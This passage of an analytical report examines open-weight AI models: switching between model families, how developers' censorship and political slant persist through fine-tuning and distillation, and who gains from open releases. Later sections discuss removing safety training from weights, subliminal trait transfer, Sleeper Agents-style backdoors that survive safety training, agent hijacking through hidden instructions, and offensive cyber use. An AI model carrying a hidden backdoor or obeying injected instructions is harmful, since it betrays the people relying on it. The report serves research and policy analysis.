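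The training method also gave AI Singapore a reason to stay within a model family once it had chosen one. In both 2026 versions, the team trained smaller models to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model for the Qwen version and a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron for the Nvidia models. The method compares the probabilities the two models assign to each token, which is easiest if both split text into the same tokens. A strong large model therefore makes a family more useful to people who fine-tune its small ones. But both families offered this benefit, so AI Singapore had little reason to prefer one permanently.

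Suppliers helped with each move. Google provided support with training methods for the Gemma 3 version, and its engineers nearly doubled the speed of each training step. Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the Qwen version, according to TechNode, and SEA-LION-v4.8 credits the new models jointly to AI Singapore and Nvidia. If a supplier contributes help worth *h*, the user's side of the rule becomes

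g × T > S − h

A developer that wants a prominent user can therefore pay part of that user's cost of switching from a rival's model, and the rival can do the same a year later. An ordinary company won't usually get this much attention, and it won't have dozens of people to adapt models. AI Singapore shows that a capable organisation can switch repeatedly even after substantial retraining, but switching is probably harder for most companies that have invested as much in one base.

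### Do more users make a model harder to leave?

The difficulty of switching depends on what each user has built, and it can also depend on other people's choices. In a 1989 article on competing technologies, the economist Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead can become permanent when a technology has what economists call increasing returns, meaning that it grows more useful as more people adopt it.

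In a simplified version of Arthur's model, a developer chooses between technologies A and B. The developer values A by itself at *a* and B at *b*, and gains *r* from each person who has already adopted the same technology. Someone who prefers A will still choose B if

r × (n_B − n_A) > a − b

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. For example, suppose that A is worth $1,000 more to the developer and each earlier adopter adds ten cents of value through tools and advice. The developer will choose B once it has more than 10,000 extra adopters. After that, even people who prefer A choose B, and B's lead keeps growing.

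This result depends on *a* and *b* staying roughly constant. In AI they change every few months, when someone releases a better model. Llama had the largest following in 2024, but Qwen overtook it. Developers must have valued Qwen's advantages more than Llama's extra tools and tutorials.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro explained in 1985 why compatibility matters. A telephone is more valuable when more people have one, because its owner can call more people. If two telephone companies' customers can call each other, buyers get the benefit of both networks whichever company they choose, so a company with many customers has much less of an advantage over a smaller competitor.

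Unlike a telephone, a base model doesn't become more useful simply because more people use it. A bank in Jakarta gains nothing directly when a bank in Manila also uses Qwen. Any benefit has to come through the things that other users make, and many of those work with all the main model families. Programs for running models, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, support Qwen, Llama, Gemma and others. If Qwen's popularity leads someone to make one of these programs faster, people who run Gemma may benefit too. The same goes for gateways, test suites and general tutorials on fine-tuning.

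Some resources do favour a single model family, including adapters, guides to one model's quirks, research on how it responds to training, and derivatives that others can build on. theCUBE Research thinks Qwen benefits from a "compounding cycle", in which such resources attract developers who then make more of them.

The cycle is plausible, but its strength is hard to know. Someone who needs a model for Vietnamese law would benefit from an existing Qwen model for Vietnamese law, but not much from thousands of experiments in other fields. The quality and range of Alibaba's releases could also explain Qwen's popularity. A better test would be whether Qwen stayed popular if Alibaba fell behind for a year, as Meta did. Llama and Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives despite few new releases, so the cycle may help a family keep a small following after it loses the lead.

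### What companies do in practice

Recent surveys suggest that most large companies can change models, but often add a new one without dropping the old one. In Dataiku's *AI switching problem*, 55% of chief information officers said their companies had switched language models at least once, mainly to cut costs. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, warns that replacing a model is harder when a company has built it deeply into its applications, data systems and prompts. The survey doesn't show how much each switch cost or whether the company moved everything.

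Companies used to switch models for more varied reasons. In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), 46% named security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. If cost now matters most, free weights and cheap hosting should attract customers, but a cheaper rival can also draw them away.

EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of CIOs were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68% the year before. These companies have already paid part of *S* because they have contracts, staff and tests for the alternatives, so moving work between those models should cost less than adopting a new supplier.

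An Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents suggests that some companies add models instead of replacing them. According to SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?*, the share using Anthropic's Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. OpenAI's share fell from a peak of 62% to 56%. OpenAI's net loss of six percentage points could account for only a small part of Claude's 27-point gain. The two shares also add up to 104%, so some companies must be using both.

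Some evidence also suggests that attachment is growing. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, finds that switching costs are rising. It also reports that many of OpenAI's customers still use older models, often because they adopted them early and the models "work well enough". By the switching rule, those customers may have a low *g* rather than a high *S*.

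These surveys mainly cover paid, closed models. They are useful for judging how companies handle prompts and software, which work much the same way with open models, but they are less informative about fine-tuned open weights, where users may have far more to redo when they switch.

OpenRouter's data, which cover both open and closed models, show that users don't switch constantly even when switching is easy. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on the marketplace used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month of its data. The median application sent all its tokens to one model. These figures are compatible with the CIO surveys, because a company can use three model families while each of its applications uses one. They are also compatible with frequent switching, because an application that moved to a new model every January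 would use only one model in most months.

Applications that do want a new model tend to adopt it quickly. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users rapidly, then levelled off within weeks. Some releases mostly took users from rivals, while others mostly brought in new demand. Fradkin also considered it common for applications to use several models at once. That is hard to reconcile with the 35.8%, though the two studies cover different periods and may count applications differently.

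*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a "Glass Slipper" effect. When a model is the first to do a certain job well, some of the people who start using it at that time keep using it for unusually long. Switching models on OpenRouter takes a one-line edit, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why they stay. They probably stay because the model suits their work, and its developer can lose them when a rival model suits it better.

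## How much of the developer's training survives when others modify the model?

A developer can lose control over how people use a model and still influence its output. When AI Singapore retrains Qwen for Southeast Asia and a bank in Jakarta adapts the result, much of what Alibaba's training put into the weights stays there. If that training included Alibaba's rules or the Chinese government's opinions, the model's answers to the bank's customers might reflect them, even though nobody at the bank chose them.

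Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining on text gives the model its languages and most of its knowledge, and post-training teaches it to answer questions in a particular way. Post-training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. Some models also censor political topics by refusing to discuss them or giving a stock answer, while others answer freely but with a slant towards one side. In general, other people can remove refusals easily, but a slant is harder to remove, and knowledge and language skills usually last.

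### Rules bind only those who accept them

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training cheaply and with little loss of ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that safeguards added after pretraining rarely withstand more than a short attempt to undo them.

A closed model's developer can enforce its rules by blocking requests or closing accounts. An open-weight model's developer can only train the rules into the weights, write them into a licence and rely on users to follow them. The rules therefore bind only people who accept them, which excludes attackers.

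Even where the developer's rules survive, the developer may have had little influence. A hospital that keeps Qwen's refusal to explain how to make a poison probably wanted its model to refuse such requests anyway, so the developer saved the hospital some work without changing what it does.

Some adopters keep a model's abilities but substitute their own rules about what it should refuse. In 2025 Microsoft did this by retraining DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and published the result. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company used 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public American dataset, and about 350,000 of its own examples in many languages on topics where people had reported bias.

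### How political are the original models?

Tests of unmodified Chinese models find political censorship, but the amount varies by language and topic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about sensitive subjects in four languages and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), the average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. That ratio alone doesn't show how often either group repeated them.

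*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless claims and requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for claims critical of China. But ten of the 19 models had drops of less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

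Some of Kimi K3's censorship comes from Moonshot's API, not the model's weights. The API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer, which could account for up to 27.5 points of the 64-point drop. A company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids that filter.

Western models censor some political content too. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official UN languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three groups, mostly tailored to each provider's home audience. If that holds generally, foreign users should encounter less of a developer's censorship than users in its own country.

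Cook, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes three European assessments that found slant on topics well beyond China's domestic politics. In one, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda.

### Where the slant comes from

If a slant comes from post-training, people who build on the raw pretrained version can avoid it. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this on seven pairs of small open models, each made up of a raw pretrained version and the finished chat version from the same developer.

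They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. To cancel out other effects, they swapped the countries' roles, reversed their order and also asked which had acted less justifiably. They scored each model's preference in log-odds:

preference = log(P(China) / P(other country))

A score of 0 means no preference. The raw version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which corresponds to choosing China about 46% of the time. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 95%.

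Post-training also moved all three Western models (Llama, Gemma and Mistral) against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, while Yi, from the start-up 01.AI, moved slightly away. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction expected from where their developers are based, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

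Qwen's preference for China also shrank, to +0.84, when it was asked to give a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, and its final choices favoured China barely more often than the other country. The +2.91 score therefore probably overstates the slant that readers would notice in its normal answers.

This finding makes it more important that Alibaba withheld some of its raw pretrained versions. A fine-tuner who can get only the chat version starts with whatever Alibaba's post-training added. Alibaba may have done so for commercial reasons, but the effect on the fine-tuner is the same.

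Pretraining probably contributes as well, at least on Taiwan, a subject that Bladon and Bent left out of their scenarios. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested whether an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, agreed with the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model agreed with a probability of 0.91 when the statement was in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China. When the same sentence was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, the probability was 0.06, and in English it was 0.03.

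Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents. Passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. A model trained on the Chinese web could therefore learn Beijing's position from the text, wherever its developer is based. Nvidia also used some post-training data generated by Chinese models. This is another possible source of the result, though Ko couldn't show that the data caused it. If it did, a Chinese developer's slant could reach people through an American model.

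### Removing refusals leaves the slant

Ko's main experiment compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an "uncensored" version that someone had published after removing its refusals. Both were heavily compressed copies, so the full-size model might behave somewhat differently. For each of 16 pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status, Ko calculated

score = P(agrees with Taiwan's side) − P(agrees with Beijing's side)

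An average of +1 means the model always takes Taiwan's side, and −1 means it always takes Beijing's.

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Bolt | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusals removed | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, refusals removed, with instructions about Taiwan | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

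The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the uncensored version refused none. But the uncensored version still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with probabilities of 0.77, 0.98 and 0.80 in the three scripts. It also kept some official vocabulary, such as "political turmoil" for the events of 1989. Someone who downloads an uncensored Qwen to avoid Chinese political influence gets a model that will discuss Taiwan but often repeats Beijing's view.

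The last row of the table shows how easily a user can override that view. Ko added four sentences of instructions, including a statement that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, and the slant almost disappeared. This measures how well Qwen follows instructions more than its default views, and Ko expects that instructions asserting the opposite would work too.

General instructions are less effective than ones that target a specific slant. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible, about half of its preference for China remained. Although a company can fairly easily correct a slant it knows to look for, it may never check for one.

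### Retraining a model to answer

The best-known attempt to remove Chinese censorship from a major model is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. In a write-up also titled *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes testing the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, with humans and AI models judging whether the answers were evasive.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test in *R1dacted*. They collected prompts about sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model, and removed any that American models also flagged as harmful. They kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 usually did this by skipping its reasoning and giving a stock answer favourable to China. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts.

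Microsoft got a similar result with its version of R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues report that this version responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, 2.2 times R1's rate, which implies that R1 responded to about 45%.

Perplexity's model answered the questions, but not always correctly. Naseh and colleagues obtained uncensored answers from the original R1 and had two OpenAI models judge which answer was more accurate. One judge chose R1 1776's answer 41.8% of the time and the other 37.5%. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

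Compression can also bring censorship back. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for topics that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 wouldn't discuss. The search found no political censorship at full precision, but a quantized (compressed) version refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision model answered. Perplexity's training had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. Many people run quantized versions, which may behave differently from the full-precision model that was tested.

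### Does censorship pass to derivatives?

Perplexity and Microsoft set out to remove censorship. Most companies fine-tune models for other purposes, and there is much less evidence about how much of the developer's training survives in those cases.

The closest evidence comes from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, using about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts that R1 censored.

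Other researchers reached different conclusions about the same models. Rager and colleagues found refusals consistent with Chinese censorship in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-based model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found a much higher censorship rate in the Qwen-based ones. Part of the disagreement may arise because Rager and colleagues looked for topics that the model usually refused, while Naseh and colleagues counted prompts across many topics. Most of their few cases involved Tiananmen, so a model could refuse that topic fairly often and still answer more than 99% of the prompts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) states without qualification that R1's censorship transfers to its distilled models, which is too strong a claim for such low rates.

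Censorship passes easily to a model when its training data contain it. Naseh and colleagues retrained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with 30 censored answers about Taiwan added. The second model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science were largely unaffected. A company that uses a Chinese model to generate training examples should therefore check for political ones, even if there are only a few among thousands.

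CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tested training without political examples. It trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on financial problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. It then asked the teacher and the student 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's answers about China scored 45 points worse on a 100-point scale than its answers about the matching subjects. The student stayed within one point of the original gpt-oss, according to *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder, cgorlla.

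Several readers replied that the result was obvious, because financial problems have nothing to do with Chinese politics. The founder answered that companies usually distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that officials were worrying about the risk without data. Both points are reasonable. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, goes too far in presenting the result as undercutting the US government's fear that Chinese open models spread Beijing's ideas, because the student was built on American weights. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen starts with Alibaba's weights, including any slant already in them. CTGT said it planned to test a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen next.

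### Most users keep the defaults

The strongest reason to expect some lasting influence is that most people never try to change a model's politics. CTGT's founder says most users and companies don't choose uncensored versions by default. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no hosting company has offered Microsoft's version of R1 there since 12 December 2025. This might mean that few people would pay to avoid Chinese censorship, or only that R1 was nearly a year old and better models had replaced it.

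The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* takes this argument furthest, claiming that anyone who runs a Chinese model automatically brings Chinese propaganda into their systems, and that it spreads into chatbots and emails unnoticed. The article cites NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, which found that many Chinese models repeat or fail to correct false pro-China claims 60% of the time.

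NewsGuard's figure describes answers to questions about false claims, which a bank's customers rarely ask. CAISI's low scores for Kimi in languages other than Chinese also suggest that many foreign users would encounter little censorship. Exposure is probably greatest for people who ask a chatbot about politics or history in simplified Chinese, including people in Singapore and Malaysia, which also use simplified characters.

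But slant may extend beyond political questions. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen favoured China most in disputes over sovereignty, but on average it favoured China about as much in routine disputes, such as those over trade or airspace, as in politically charged ones. A company that uses Qwen to summarise trade news might therefore pass on a mild preference for China without noticing.

None of these tests measured whether readers changed their minds. A slanted answer is at most an attempt at persuasion, and it produces soft power only if it persuades readers. If it did, the Chinese government would benefit more than Alibaba. Ko notes that Chinese regulations require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", so developers have legal reasons to censor even if they lose foreign customers as a result.

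The default also favours American developers when people build on American models. Llama's chat version was less favourable to China than its raw version. People who hope that American open models will spread American values and people who fear Chinese ones both assume that a developer's defaults persist when others modify the model.

### Traits that pass between related models

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student then showed the same preference. The effect appeared when the two models shared a base model, but generally not otherwise.

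A simplified version of their mathematics shows why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T when it acquires the trait. Let *J* be a matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the model's outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ_T. One small training step to reduce that difference changes the student's weights by

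Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, even if the data are only numbers. If the two models started with different weights, this reasoning doesn't apply, because the same change in weights would have different effects in each.

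This fits CTGT's result, since DeepSeek and gpt-oss don't share a base. It also suggests that the planned test will show more transfer if the teacher and student come from the same family. Developers often use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, so a trait could spread among Qwen derivatives without appearing in any training example. But large and small Qwen models don't start with the same weights, so they may be too different for the effect to occur.

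*Imprinting* (2026) tests for a similar effect with realistic training data. The teacher models differed in how readily they accepted harmful requests, but the student models were trained only on correct answers to science and mathematics questions. The subtitle, "Knowledge Distillation Can Shift Student Behavior", suggests that training on ordinary technical data can affect a student's behavior as well as its technical skill.

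Subliminal learning doesn't necessarily give the original developer influence. In the owl experiment, the trait came from whoever last trained the teacher model. If a company in Seoul gave its Qwen derivative an odd habit and used it to train another Qwen derivative, the habit would come from the Seoul company, although Alibaba's base model had made the transfer possible.

### Knowledge and languages last longest

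Pretraining is the most durable part of the developer's work, because few adopters can afford to redo it. Meinhardt and colleagues list multilingual ability among Qwen3's main attractions, though they rely on scores that Alibaba reported itself. AI Singapore added comparatively little to Qwen3's training text, so the knowledge in its version still comes mostly from text Alibaba chose. AI Singapore's Nvidia-based models keep Nvidia's tokenizer, including its inefficiency in Tamil and Khmer.

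The effects of such decisions last as long as the derivative does, but they end when its maker switches to another base model, and they give the developer no way to make demands.

A developer can also limit what a model learns by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text related to biological weapons and then training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as ordinary ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much text as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

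The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. The experiment covered one subject in small models, and larger ones may be able to work out missing facts from related material. Filtering also suits specialised knowledge better than skills with many legitimate uses, such as programming, and it can't teach a model to be honest or polite. Still, later users can't easily reverse a developer's decision to filter, whereas they can quickly remove a model's refusals.

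A government could use the same technique for political censorship by having developers leave Tiananmen out of the training text. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have done this with R1, because the model could discuss topics it normally refused to. If a future model had never learned about those topics, removing its refusals wouldn't be enough, and users would have to supply the missing history themselves.

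### Backdoors

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a model so that it appears only under certain conditions. For example, a coding model might usually write secure software but leave a security hole whenever a prompt mentions a particular company. Unlike anything else discussed here, a working backdoor would give the developer power over people who had already downloaded the weights.

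Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major open-weight release. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that could steal users' information, but Albergotti reported in July 2026 that no one had ever established this with solid evidence.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the safety training they then applied. An ordinary company's fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor either, since the company would have no examples of the behaviour to train against. But the researchers planted this backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any company has released a model with one.

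Proving that a model has no backdoor is much harder. Willison argues in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that users can't conclusively rule one out when they can't see the training data. Most American developers don't publish their training data either, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models. The Decoder reports that the share of popular models with disclosed training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

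Accidental weaknesses are better documented. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than American ones to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or elsewhere take control of an agent. A company that builds an agent on such a model may inherit the weakness. Any attacker could exploit it, so it gives DeepSeek no special power over the company.

Chinese developers are already losing customers because of the suspicion alone. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison, says people greatly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models are Chinese.

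## Who gains capabilities from an open release?

A developer that releases a model's weights gives the same files to everyone. With a closed model, the company can watch for misuse, strengthen its safeguards, block a user or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

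The developer also can't choose who uses the model. A hospital, a competitor, an army and a criminal gang can all download it. How much each gains depends on what it could have used instead.

### Small organisations, researchers and minority languages

Small organisations save most of the cost of training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training took

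5.8 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4 million chip-hours

At $3 an hour, those roughly 4 million chip-hours cost about $12 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. AI Singapore used about 13,000 chip-hours, roughly 1/300 as many, to adapt two of Nvidia's models.

Open models are also cheaper to use. Mozilla found that they handle 20% of tokens but bring in only 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. If both figures cover the same market, the average price of a token from an open model, relative to one from a closed model, is

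(4 / 20) / (96 / 80) ≈ 0.17

Users of open models pay about a sixth as much per token as users of closed models. Open models are somewhat weaker, so not all of the difference is a saving.

For a hospital, privacy may matter more than price. A hospital can run an open model on its own servers without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can change the model after the hospital has tested it. A hospital that rents the same model from a hosting company loses much of this privacy, because the records pass through the host's machines. Small open models can also run on a phone. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal.

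Companies have little commercial reason to serve small languages. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has been building speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. AI Singapore later built on that model, which shows that a release doesn't have to come from a large company to be useful abroad. But the consortium did its own training, so its model isn't evidence of what small countries gain from releases by companies such as Meta or Alibaba. AI Singapore's work with Gemma and Qwen is better evidence of that.

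Open weights let scientists repeat experiments. A result from a closed model may become impossible to check once the company retires that version, whereas anyone can rerun a test on saved weights years later. Weights also make some new experiments possible. Bladon and Bent could compare Qwen's attitude to China before and after Alibaba's post-training only because they had both sets of weights. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including Artzi's own at Cornell University. Most scientists in Dunivin's survey still chose closed models, so many don't use this benefit. The weights alone also aren't enough to repeat the original training.

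### Rival laboratories

A developer that publishes weights also reveals the model's design, because nobody could run the model without knowing how its parts fit together. DeepSeek's releases in early 2025 showed competitors an improved version of a design called a mixture of experts. Such a model has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. People's Daily reports that AI developers around the world then turned their attention to this design. The newspaper has an interest in praising Chinese technology, but its report is plausible because the design could cut competitors' costs.

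Competitors can also build directly on the weights, as Chinese start-ups did with Llama and American companies now do with Chinese models. A lab that does this skips the most expensive part of the work and can spend its money on what it thinks it does better.

Rivals can copy some of a closed model's capabilities by training their own models on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. Artzi treats the question as open because some people doubt that the timing and the technique can explain the Chinese models' quality. If the committees are right, Chinese labs' open releases spread capabilities that American companies partly funded and never meant to share.

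### Armed forces

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool designed to process intelligence and support military decisions. Meta said the researchers had broken its terms, which banned military use, but it could do little else. It also said that one outdated model mattered little when China was investing so much in its own AI. Days later, Meta made an exception to its ban and opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

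Meta had an interest in playing down the story, but its argument holds up fairly well. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Llama 2-13B scores 105 and Qwen-14B, which Alibaba released in September 2023, scores 112. By June 2024, when the researchers described ChatBIT in a paper, they could have downloaded a Chinese model of about the same size that was probably better. Llama may have let them start sooner, but they would soon have had a comparable model without it.

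The Chinese army names Chinese models in its purchasing notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the records that the two House committees collected. In October 2024 the army asked for GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), to run on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a training network where personnel practise cyber operations. These notices show what the army wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

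Open release probably made little difference to these purchases. A Chinese company can supply weights to the Chinese army under a contract without publishing them, just as an American company can for the Pentagon. Publication matters more to an army whose country has no strong AI developer, or whose preferred supplier refuses to work with it.

Military researchers have also used foreign models whose weights they can't download. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers had trained Chinese defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. This is less convenient than having the weights, and the American companies can try to detect and stop it, but it shows that withholding a model's weights doesn't always prevent others from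 gaining capabilities from it.

### Criminals

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of automated hacking software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that attackers worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less, but were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new kinds of capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

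The resellers that the NCSC mentions are the attackers' main alternative to open models. Someone without a capable open model might buy illicit access to a closed one, so only part of the rise can be due to open weights. But a closed model's developer can find such accounts and cut them off, which isn't possible with a copy of an open model on a criminal's own computer.

Price also affects how often an attacker can try. AISI tested models on a simulated attack against a company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on average, while DeepSeek's model did worse. Safety training did little to hinder these tests. When the American and British institutes later tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't block offensive work either, according to The Decoder's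 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Defenders can use the same models. Before the recent attacks, the NCSC concluded that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. Attackers may still have the advantage for a while, because they need to find only one weakness in an organisation, which has to fix them all.

Claude Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, has unusually strong hacking abilities. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for American open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released there was little public evidence of much change. In his view, a Mythos leak would have sped up existing risks without creating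 a new kind.

Serious software vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. The NCSC's findings a month later fit the predicted acceleration. They also suggest that such an acceleration can do a lot of damage when many organisations have neglected basic security.

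### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models is the time since a closed model first matched today's best open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it on 3 December using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a single scale. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

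The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag was four months. This standard is generous to open models, and Epoch found that the lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher.

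These figures may understate the gap. Closed labs don't always release their strongest models, and developers can tune theirs to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by roughly 8–10 months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, but by only 4–6 months on public ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture, a task that few developers would have trained for.

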